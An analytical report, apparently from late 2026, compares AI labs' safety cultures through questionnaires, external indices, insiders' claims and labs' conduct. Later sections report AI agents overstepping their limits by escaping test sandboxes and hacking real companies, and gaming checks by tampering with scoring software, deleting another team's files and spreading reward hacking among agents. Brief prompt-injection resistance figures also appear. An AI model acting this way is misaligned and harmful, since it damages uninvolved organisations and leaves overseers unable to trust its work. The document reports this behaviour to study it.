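There is some evidence for counting what employees do. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year hospital study by Neal and Griffin in which safety climate did not directly predict accidents the following year, but staff's safety behaviour did. Climate seemed to affect behaviour through motivation. If so, counting what people do measures a more direct influence on accidents than asking how they feel about the workplace.

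But the reply assumes that small failures are linked to catastrophic ones, which nobody has tested for AI. Suppose that safety climate has a correlation of 0.3 with near misses, that near misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the risk of catastrophe, and that climate is related to that risk only through near misses. The correlation between climate and the risk is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so a bet that the lab with the better climate has the lower risk would be right about 55% of the time. Nuclear engineers know in some detail how a shutdown can turn into a meltdown, but AI researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would begin. A lab could therefore follow every procedure and still be exposed to a danger that none of its procedures address.

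Incident counts also need to be reported honestly and adjusted for how much each lab does. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of punishment or of losing a bonus. A lab where people admit mistakes freely might therefore record more near misses than a secretive one. Nuclear plants partly avoid this because NRC inspectors record problems themselves, whereas each AI lab currently largely decides which of its incidents to disclose. The NRC also adjusts shutdown counts for how long a reactor has been running. Labs would need a similar adjustment, since one that runs ten times as many AI agents will have more incidents even if it is equally careful.

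Embedded evaluators could do some of this counting, and they could get around the shortage of labs by studying teams. The psychologist Dov Zohar surveyed 53 work groups at a single manufacturing company and found that their safety climate predicted minor injuries over the next five months. A lab with more than 5,000 employees has enough teams to check whether safety climate also predicts skipped tests and ignored alerts. If it did, that would show that the questionnaire can identify careless teams within one lab, where everybody has the same executives and roughly the same idea of what careful means. Ranking labs would still require evidence that the scores mean the same thing at each lab.

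## What do external indices measure, and do they agree with insiders?

When staff at two labs fill in a questionnaire, they may apply different standards. An outside index largely avoids this problem, because the same people judge every lab by the same criteria. The best-known indices come from the Future of Life Institute; SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk; and AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman. These indices are based on what companies publish or choose to disclose and what journalists report. If an index ranks the labs as insiders do, the agreement seems to support both rankings, but only to the extent that the index and the insiders reached them independently.

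### Seven reviewers and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

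Six academics and the founder of an advocacy group then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer can base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats whistleblowers. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

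Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored between Meta and xAI, while DeepSeek and Mistral scored lowest.

Governance is the domain closest to safety culture. It covers a company's legal structure, whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and whether employees can raise concerns without fear. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

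The institute acknowledges several limits of this method. It can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It has difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It also says that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture", so the index may be a poor way to rank companies' safety cultures.

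The institute also campaigns on AI policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Pessimism about the whole industry would not change the ranking, but some indicators reward companies for sharing the institute's outlook. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another covers whether its leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risks, so a company could score higher on it without testing its models any better. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies whose customers can download and modify their models.

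### How secure is Anthropic's lead?

In news reports, Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C, which makes the difference look clearer than it is. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, probably because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades, and Anthropic's is 0.38 higher. Nobody outside the institute can calculate a margin of error for that difference, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

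Whether Anthropic's lead exceeds the margin of error depends on how much the gap between the two companies' scores varied among the seven reviewers. For a rough estimate, suppose each reviewer gave both companies an overall score. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across reviewers, the average gap has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √7, or about 0.19. With only seven reviewers, the 95% margin of error is then about ±0.46, which is larger than Anthropic's lead. If the standard deviation is 0.3, which is one step on the grading scale, the margin is ±0.28 and the lead exceeds it. The real margin may be wider, since not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute could settle the question by publishing the spread of grades without the reviewers' names.

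No plausible margin would put xAI level with Anthropic, which is two full points ahead.

Judging by the letter grades, governance contributes more to Anthropic's lead over OpenAI than any other domain. Anthropic's B is one point above OpenAI's C, and since governance is one of six domains, that adds about 0.17 points to the overall gap, or roughly two fifths of it. Governance is also the domain in which reviewers rely most on what insiders have told the press.

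### Scoring culture from a document

SaferAI assesses only safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and since revised, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Unlike the institute, SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check the scores.

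Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

These scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 ratings update. The paper's score for Anthropic is based on a framework that the company replaced in February 2026. The new framework dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause. The criterion on halting development when safeguards fall short makes up 3.25% of the total score, and Anthropic scored 50% on it. If Anthropic had scored 10%, as Google DeepMind did, its total would have been 1.3 points lower and it would not have ranked first.

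SaferAI scores culture on three criteria: tone from the top, risk culture and speak-up culture. The Future of Life Institute's score sheet *Risk Governance* (July 2025) uses the same criteria, which together make up 10% of the governance score. Governance is a quarter of the total, so culture counts for 2.5% of a company's rating.

Even that small share depends on wording. For tone from the top, the SaferAI paper gives xAI 50%, partly because xAI writes in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security". Any company could write that sentence, whatever its practices. For risk culture, the chip maker NVIDIA scores highest, at 75%, because it promises to interview its engineers about early signs of risk and to hold regular safety drills. These promises are better evidence because an auditor could check when the last drill took place.

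Speak-up culture shows most clearly how much ratings depend on the choice of document. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute assessed nearly the same subject but ranked OpenAI and xAI in opposite orders. SaferAI gave Anthropic 90% for promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no use of non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It gave xAI 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers, and OpenAI 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. OpenAI makes that promise in a separate policy, which the Future of Life Institute counts but SaferAI doesn't. When the institute's staff rated companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, OpenAI averaged 5.4 out of 10 and xAI 1.0.

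xAI scored 50% for culture overall on the July 2025 score sheet, second only to Anthropic's 63% and far above OpenAI's 12%. xAI released Grok 4 that month, and Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks condemned the release. The next month xAI weakened its framework, for example by dropping a commitment to have outside testers check its safeguards. Yet xAI's three culture scores in SaferAI's later paper average 58%, slightly higher than in July.

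These scores seem to measure how well a company writes about culture. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that the scores may overrate companies that make detailed promises and don't keep them, and they cite Grok 4's missing report as a broken promise. The scores may also underrate a careful company that writes little down.

AI Lab Watch covers more than frameworks, which can change how labs rank. It scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. SaferAI says this is because Meta commits more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion. Broader assessments also count safety research and system cards. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025, so it doesn't reflect changes at the labs since then.

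### Where insiders and indices agree

The table compares the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index with SaferAI's scores. Its last column contains the July 2025 culture scores.

| Lab | Index score | Index governance grade | SaferAI overall | SaferAI governance | Culture, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 34% | 49% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 33% | 35% | 12% |
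| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 20% | 12% | 7% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | 15% | 3% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 16% | 16% | 50% |

The two overall rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Two random rankings of five labs would agree at least this closely about one time in 24.

Both indices rank xAI last, and insiders such as Marks and Rosie Campbell also ranked it low when comparing labs. Neither Marks nor Campbell had worked at xAI, so the agreement is mostly among outsiders.

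Insiders disagree more about the top of the ranking. Jacob Coxon had the impression that people at Anthropic understood the stakes better than people at OpenAI, which fits Anthropic's first place, but he judged that neither company was acting responsibly. The index's grades for existential safety are closer to that judgment than its overall ranking is. Both companies received a D+ in this domain, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that neither had an explicit strategy. Evan Hubinger later said much the same about Anthropic.

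The researchers Steven Adler described seem to reverse the ranking, because they think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. The index can't show that they are wrong, because it grades safety practices and doesn't account for how powerful a company's models are. DeepSeek, for example, received an F even though it had none of the ten most capable models when the institute chose which companies to grade.

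There is almost nothing to compare with the indices for Google DeepMind and Meta, because none of the ten prominent statements discussed earlier ranks either of them from inside knowledge. The agreement between insiders and indices is therefore limited to low ratings of xAI and, less firmly, to placing Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in some respects.

### The same evidence counted twice

External indices and insiders' comparisons are based on much of the same evidence, so this limited agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were based on different evidence.

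Three indices put Anthropic above xAI, but these are not three independent findings because the indices share material. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers do the scoring. The institute's list of each company's technical safety research builds on AI Lab Watch's list.

The institute's index also relies on insiders. Its indicator for reporting culture covers whistleblowing cases, leaks and resignations over safety, many of which the institute's staff find in the press. The entry for OpenAI lists its safety-driven resignations, the dispute over its exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination. Google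 DeepMind's entry includes the case of an engineer who says Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. xAI's entry includes a leak about a project in which the company asked staff to record their faces to train Grok, and Meta's includes the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. A job seeker who reads former employees' criticism of OpenAI and then sees a low governance grade for the company may be getting the same people's views twice.

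These accounts probably affected the grades. The four leading labs scored almost the same on the quality of their whistleblowing policies (Anthropic 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7), but their governance grades range from B to D+. Some of that range is due to legal structure and to only Anthropic and OpenAI publishing a full policy. Reviewers also commented that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies. Anthropic's entry lists no incidents, though that is weak evidence of a healthier culture.

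The OpenAI and Anthropic entries also leave out some resignations. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that researchers responsible for safety had publicly quit leading labs, including these two, within a single week. The institute counts departures linked to safety governance as evidence, and its cut-off came more than three months after that report. Its staff may have decided that departures such as Zoë Hitzig's, over advertising at OpenAI, didn't qualify. Mrinank Sharma's parting warning at Anthropic seems more relevant, and including it might have lowered the company's score in the domain where its lead is largest.

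Agreement between an index and insiders is weaker evidence when the index is partly based on insiders' accounts in the press. Suppose two labs are equally likely to be the safer one. Insiders' press accounts identify the safer lab 70% of the time, and an index compiled without using the press does so 80% of the time. When the two agree, they are right about 90% of the time. If the index's verdict is instead taken from the press accounts in half of all cases and reached independently in the rest, the two agree more often, but they are right only 78% of the time when they do.

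The indices also influence insiders. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its company survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". An engineer who says her lab leads the industry on safety may be repeating a ranking she saw in the index.

The domain on current harms is probably the most independent part of the index, because it includes standard tests of how models behave, and resignations don't affect those scores. Anthropic received a B− there, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D− and xAI an F, which matches the overall order. But the domain also covers incidents reported in the press, and every reviewer received the evidence for all six domains. Reading about a company's resignations might therefore lead a reviewer to grade it more harshly in other domains too.

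The institute asks for better evidence in its notes on best practice for reporting culture: at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No company's entry cites such a survey.

### Did xAI get worse, or only quieter?

In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index, Anthropic scored highest in every domain and xAI came fourth of eight companies. By the summer, xAI was seventh of nine and its grade had dropped from D to F. The reviewers seem to have come to agree with Barak and Marks, who had criticised xAI a year earlier.

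The change in rank exaggerates xAI's fall. In the winter, the companies in fourth to seventh place all received a D. In the summer, only 0.23 points separated fifth place from seventh, and a change of one full grade in a single domain moves a company's score by 0.17. Improvements at other companies only partly explain the fall, because Meta was the only one of the three companies that overtook xAI to raise its grade. Alibaba Cloud stayed at D−, and Z.ai fell from a D to a D−.

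Some of the change was in disclosure. xAI had returned the institute's survey for earlier editions but did not return this one, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The institute had to use xAI's answers from the previous winter to assess the company's whistleblowing policy.

Disclosure doesn't explain everything, though. Reviewers failed xAI on current harms after reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale and to undress people in photographs, including minors. A company with a strong safety culture would probably have prevented much of this. But the institute had also just added two indicators to that domain, on serious incidents and military use, which may partly explain why xAI's grade fell. xAI's safety culture may have been just as weak when the company ranked fourth.

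The Future of Life Institute lists no progress by xAI since the winter and reports no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team. The reviewers can't tell whether xAI has no such team or has one and doesn't tell outsiders about it, but almost anyone who works there could.

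## Does what the labs have done bear the judgments out?

Some of the insiders' claims are specific enough to check against what the labs later did. In the table below, a claim is borne out if evidence that the speaker did not supply shows it is true. It can be a company document, an outsider's measurement, or several first-hand witnesses to the same events. A claim is contradicted if such evidence shows it is false, and undecided if there is no such evidence or the evidence is consistent with the claim being either true or false.

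| Claim | Who made or held it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alignment team was short of computing power | Jan Leike, 2024 | Borne out |
| xAI neglects safety | Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks, 2025 | Borne out |
| xAI did not test Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities | A possible reading of Marks, 2025 | Undecided |
| Anthropic has bound itself to stop if it can't keep risks acceptable, whatever its rivals do | A common reading of Anthropic's own policy | Contradicted |
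| Anthropic holds back where its rivals would not | Part of Anthropic's founding premise, as Zarkesh describes it | Undecided |
| OpenAI's leaders can't be trusted to put safety first | Anthropic's founders, according to former employees | Undecided |

These results leave out Steven Adler's report that many researchers think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed, because nobody could check it in time. People who make checkable claims have usually taken some care to be specific, so the results probably make insiders' remarks in general look more reliable than they are.

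### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike resigned ten months later, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

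Whether a request was refused is a matter of fact, so several people's accounts are enough to support Leike's claim, though a company ledger would be better evidence. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have been colleagues of Leike's who shared his grievance.

The pledge was also vaguer than it sounded. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at its level in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had since tripled every year, it would have grown 27-fold by July 2026, and the promised fifth would have shrunk to about 0.7% of the total. "Over four years" could mean that the team would have that fifth throughout or receive it in instalments. Two employees who agreed on all the figures could therefore still disagree about whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

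Since then, OpenAI has let in outside assessors, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with strong external testing. The institute's reviewers also want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. None of this shows how much computing power OpenAI's safety researchers get now, so Leike's complaint can't be used to describe OpenAI in December 2026. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the figures.

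### xAI after Grok 4

xAI has published a framework and model cards since Barak and Marks criticised it in July 2025, though the law may be part of the reason. The Future of Life Institute counts xAI among five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

The new documents have serious gaps. According to the institute, xAI gives no data on how well its models can do AI research, and it has no procedure for using its danger thresholds to decide whether to release a model. So if a test showed that Grok had crossed one of these thresholds, xAI could still release it without breaking its own rules. These gaps, along with the sexual images of children that people made with Grok, bear out the charge of neglect.

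xAI may still have tested Grok 4 before releasing it. Its adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, and a model card published after the release can't show what xAI knew beforehand.

Barak and Marks were right about xAI without having worked there, so their success gives little reason to trust insiders on matters that only insiders can see.

### Who would stop?

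Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. Many people took this to mean Anthropic would stop even if its competitors carried on.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it described as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the new version no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

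Anthropic's commitment was weaker than it looked even before version 3.0, because it was never unconditional. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

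Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards but did not lower any already in place. Its old policy was to begin with strong safeguards, which it might weaken if competitors had none. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. For example, it had committed to protecting more capable models from theft by hostile states, and now recommends that protection to the whole industry instead.

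In return, Anthropic promised a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead, along with a public list of non-binding safety goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective than its own, if the cost is comparable.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that dropping the promise makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

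Anthropic's main argument for the weaker policy was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument depends on the low opinion of competitors that Zarkesh describes, which most of Anthropic's staff can't check from experience.

There is also evidence that Anthropic does hold back, including the delayed training run Zarkesh credits it for. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. Dario Amodei's own list of costly decisions includes strict safeguards against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks it had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons.

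The delayed training run is the closest of these to what people expected of Anthropic. But outsiders can't see when the run would otherwise have started, or whether late chips or engineering problems would have held it up anyway. Anthropic may well hold back where others wouldn't, but nobody has shown this. Showing it would also require an example of a rival that faced the same choice and went ahead.

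The other leading labs have retreated too, so Anthropic's retreat does not put it behind them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. They also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a launch without the executives' consent. A Google or Meta employee who cites version 3.0 as proof that Anthropic has given up on safety would need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to their own company.

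xAI is not among the four companies, but a company can only withdraw a promise that it has made. Counting broken pledges favours whoever pledged least.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three made their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. On this evidence, the three labs hold much the same position on pausing.

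### OpenAI gives something away

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity figures that Zarkesh called an olive branch. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next piece. The better it predicts what actually comes next, the lower its log-perplexity:

> log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the piece that came next)

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI released log-perplexity figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual drop in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

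In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern, and proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for pacing development. No competitor had promised to publish anything in return.

Someone who believes that OpenAI will never give up an advantage for safety has to explain why Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company. Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI, added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz (2026) includes the reply in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and also thanks OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage. Kokotajlo has little reason to flatter the company, so his praise is stronger evidence than an OpenAI employee's.

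But the disclosure might also serve OpenAI. Zarkesh points out that a limit based on perplexity could suit its competitive position. A steep improvement is also good publicity for a company that hopes to sell shares. Competitors presumably can't run their own models on OpenAI's private code, so they can't yet compare their figures with OpenAI's.

OpenAI's other recent decisions are just as open to interpretation. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the board of the nonprofit that controls it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, objects that an agreement with California's attorney general required OpenAI to add such a director, and that it did so only about six weeks before the deadline. But the agreement did not require OpenAI to choose someone who worries about AI. Whether people see both decisions as good faith or public relations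 will depend on how much they already trust OpenAI.

Anthropic's founders doubted that OpenAI's leaders would accept falling behind if safety required it. One disclosure that hurt OpenAI can't settle that, though it can disprove a claim that the company never acts against its interests.

### Tests that reached the real world

Labs and outside testers measure how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated networks. In 2026 it emerged that models from at least four labs had reached real systems during such tests. The table relies on the companies' statements and press reports, including *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) for OpenAI and CNN for Meta.

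| Lab | What its models did | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Entered real outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September |
| Anthropic | Took unsanctioned actions in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute reported them on 4 August |
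| Meta | Hacked another company | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems in May | The Wall Street Journal reported it, and Google confirmed it on 18 September |

Anthropic's account is unusually detailed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for the evaluator METR, the company noticed some it had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the test's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

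The British test was different because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that its Mythos 5 model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Google was less forthcoming. It confirmed its incidents only after the newspaper's report, and TechSpot complained in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that the company had "kept it quiet for months". By then, Google was one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). However, it had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with its testing partner to change the procedures.

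The companies' speed of disclosure is hard to compare. Google's incidents became public about four months after they happened, while Anthropic's January incident took about eight. But Anthropic discovered that incident only in August and published it the next month. For safety culture, the delay that matters is the time between discovery and disclosure, and Google's statement, as reported by Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), doesn't say when Google discovered its incidents.

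The labs also drew different lessons. Google said that Gemini had mistaken real companies for authorised targets and stopped once it determined that they were real. Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment, in which a model pursues something its makers do not want. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the lab's incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

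Anthropic had earlier been less frank. In a letter included in Nathan Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, it told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did. Anthropic later walked this back, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Google may still be right about its own case, since a model that stops when it notices a mistake has behaved better than one that explains the evidence away.

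Anthropic deserves credit for looking so hard and publishing what it found, but it also had other reasons to do so. It made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face, when any lab could expect questions. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to investors who could sue if it had hidden an incident.

### The price of candour

The reward for Anthropic's second search was an article by Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. The headline was accurate, but a reader who keeps a tally from such headlines will end up measuring how hard each company looks and how much it admits:

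> incidents a lab discloses = incidents that happened × share it finds × share of those it publishes

If one lab finds and publishes all four of its incidents, and another has twelve but finds six and publishes one, the second lab will look four times as safe despite having had three times as many incidents.

A lab's silence about serious incidents is reassuring only if the lab would have found and published any it had. If half of all labs have had such an incident, and a lab would find and publish one 90% of the time, its silence lowers the chance that it has had one from 50% to about 9%. If the lab would do so only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. An employee who says "we've had nothing like what happened at Anthropic" should therefore be able to say how many records the company searched.

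One way to avoid this problem is to count only the incidents that outsiders revealed, since these don't depend on the lab's honesty. This excludes Anthropic's four self-reported incidents and leaves Anthropic with the British test, Google with the Wall Street Journal's story, and OpenAI with the attack on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that OpenAI's agents also took unauthorised actions in a British evaluation. Each lab then has one or two incidents, which is far too few to rank them, but Anthropic no longer appears to have by far the worst record.

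Safety frameworks can also discourage candour. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued this gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. To know how the company behaved under that pressure, an insider would have had to watch the people deciding whether a borderline test result counted as crossing the threshold.

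### Whose agents cheat?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of AI models that does not rely on the labs' own reports. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario described by Faisal, an agent had to free up storage space, and deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the results from the tracker and from Faisal's report:

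| Model | Maker | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

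Jacob Coxon thought that people at Anthropic took the dangers of AI more seriously than people at OpenAI, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Anthropic first. But OpenAI's models cheated least, so these results don't support the idea that the lab with the more worried staff makes better-behaved agents. The gap is small, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Anthropic may be closer to OpenAI than the table shows.

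xAI's poor result fits what Barak and Marks said about it. But Marks also ranked Google above xAI, and Google's models are both far better and somewhat worse than Grok 4.7. The difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost 55 percentage points, more than sixteen times the difference between the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both Gemini models come from the same company, so something other than company culture must account for most of that difference. Training methods, the size of the model and the time spent on fixing known faults are all plausible candidates.

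The ranking of the labs also depends on the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two Gemini 4 models best resisted instructions that attackers had hidden in the material the models were reading. Across 15 different attacks, the chance of a successful one was 2.3% for the best Gemini model, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for the worst model, made by Nvidia. A Google employee could therefore truthfully cite this result in their lab's favor, and an OpenAI employee could do the same with the result on cheating.

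Even a single model's rate of cheating can change with its setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted went on to cheat themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A lab's models could therefore look honest in Gray Swan's scenarios but cheat in a customer's team of agents. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and all five cheated.

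Gray Swan has its own interests. According to Faisal, it pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's parent body, as *OpenAI Report Card* notes. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the company publishes its data. But anyone who discounts an Anthropic engineer's praise of Anthropic has a similar reason to be cautious about Gray Swan's ranking, which put OpenAI first.

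A model's behaviour is only indirect evidence of its lab's safety culture. Managers decide how much honesty matters, researchers try to train it into the model, and the attempt works or fails for technical reasons that nobody fully understands. A careful lab can fail at this, and because customers won't pay for agents that fake their work, a lab that cares little about safety can still have reason to succeed. We would learn more from knowing whether Google measured, before release, how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats, who saw the result, and whether anyone suggested delaying the release.
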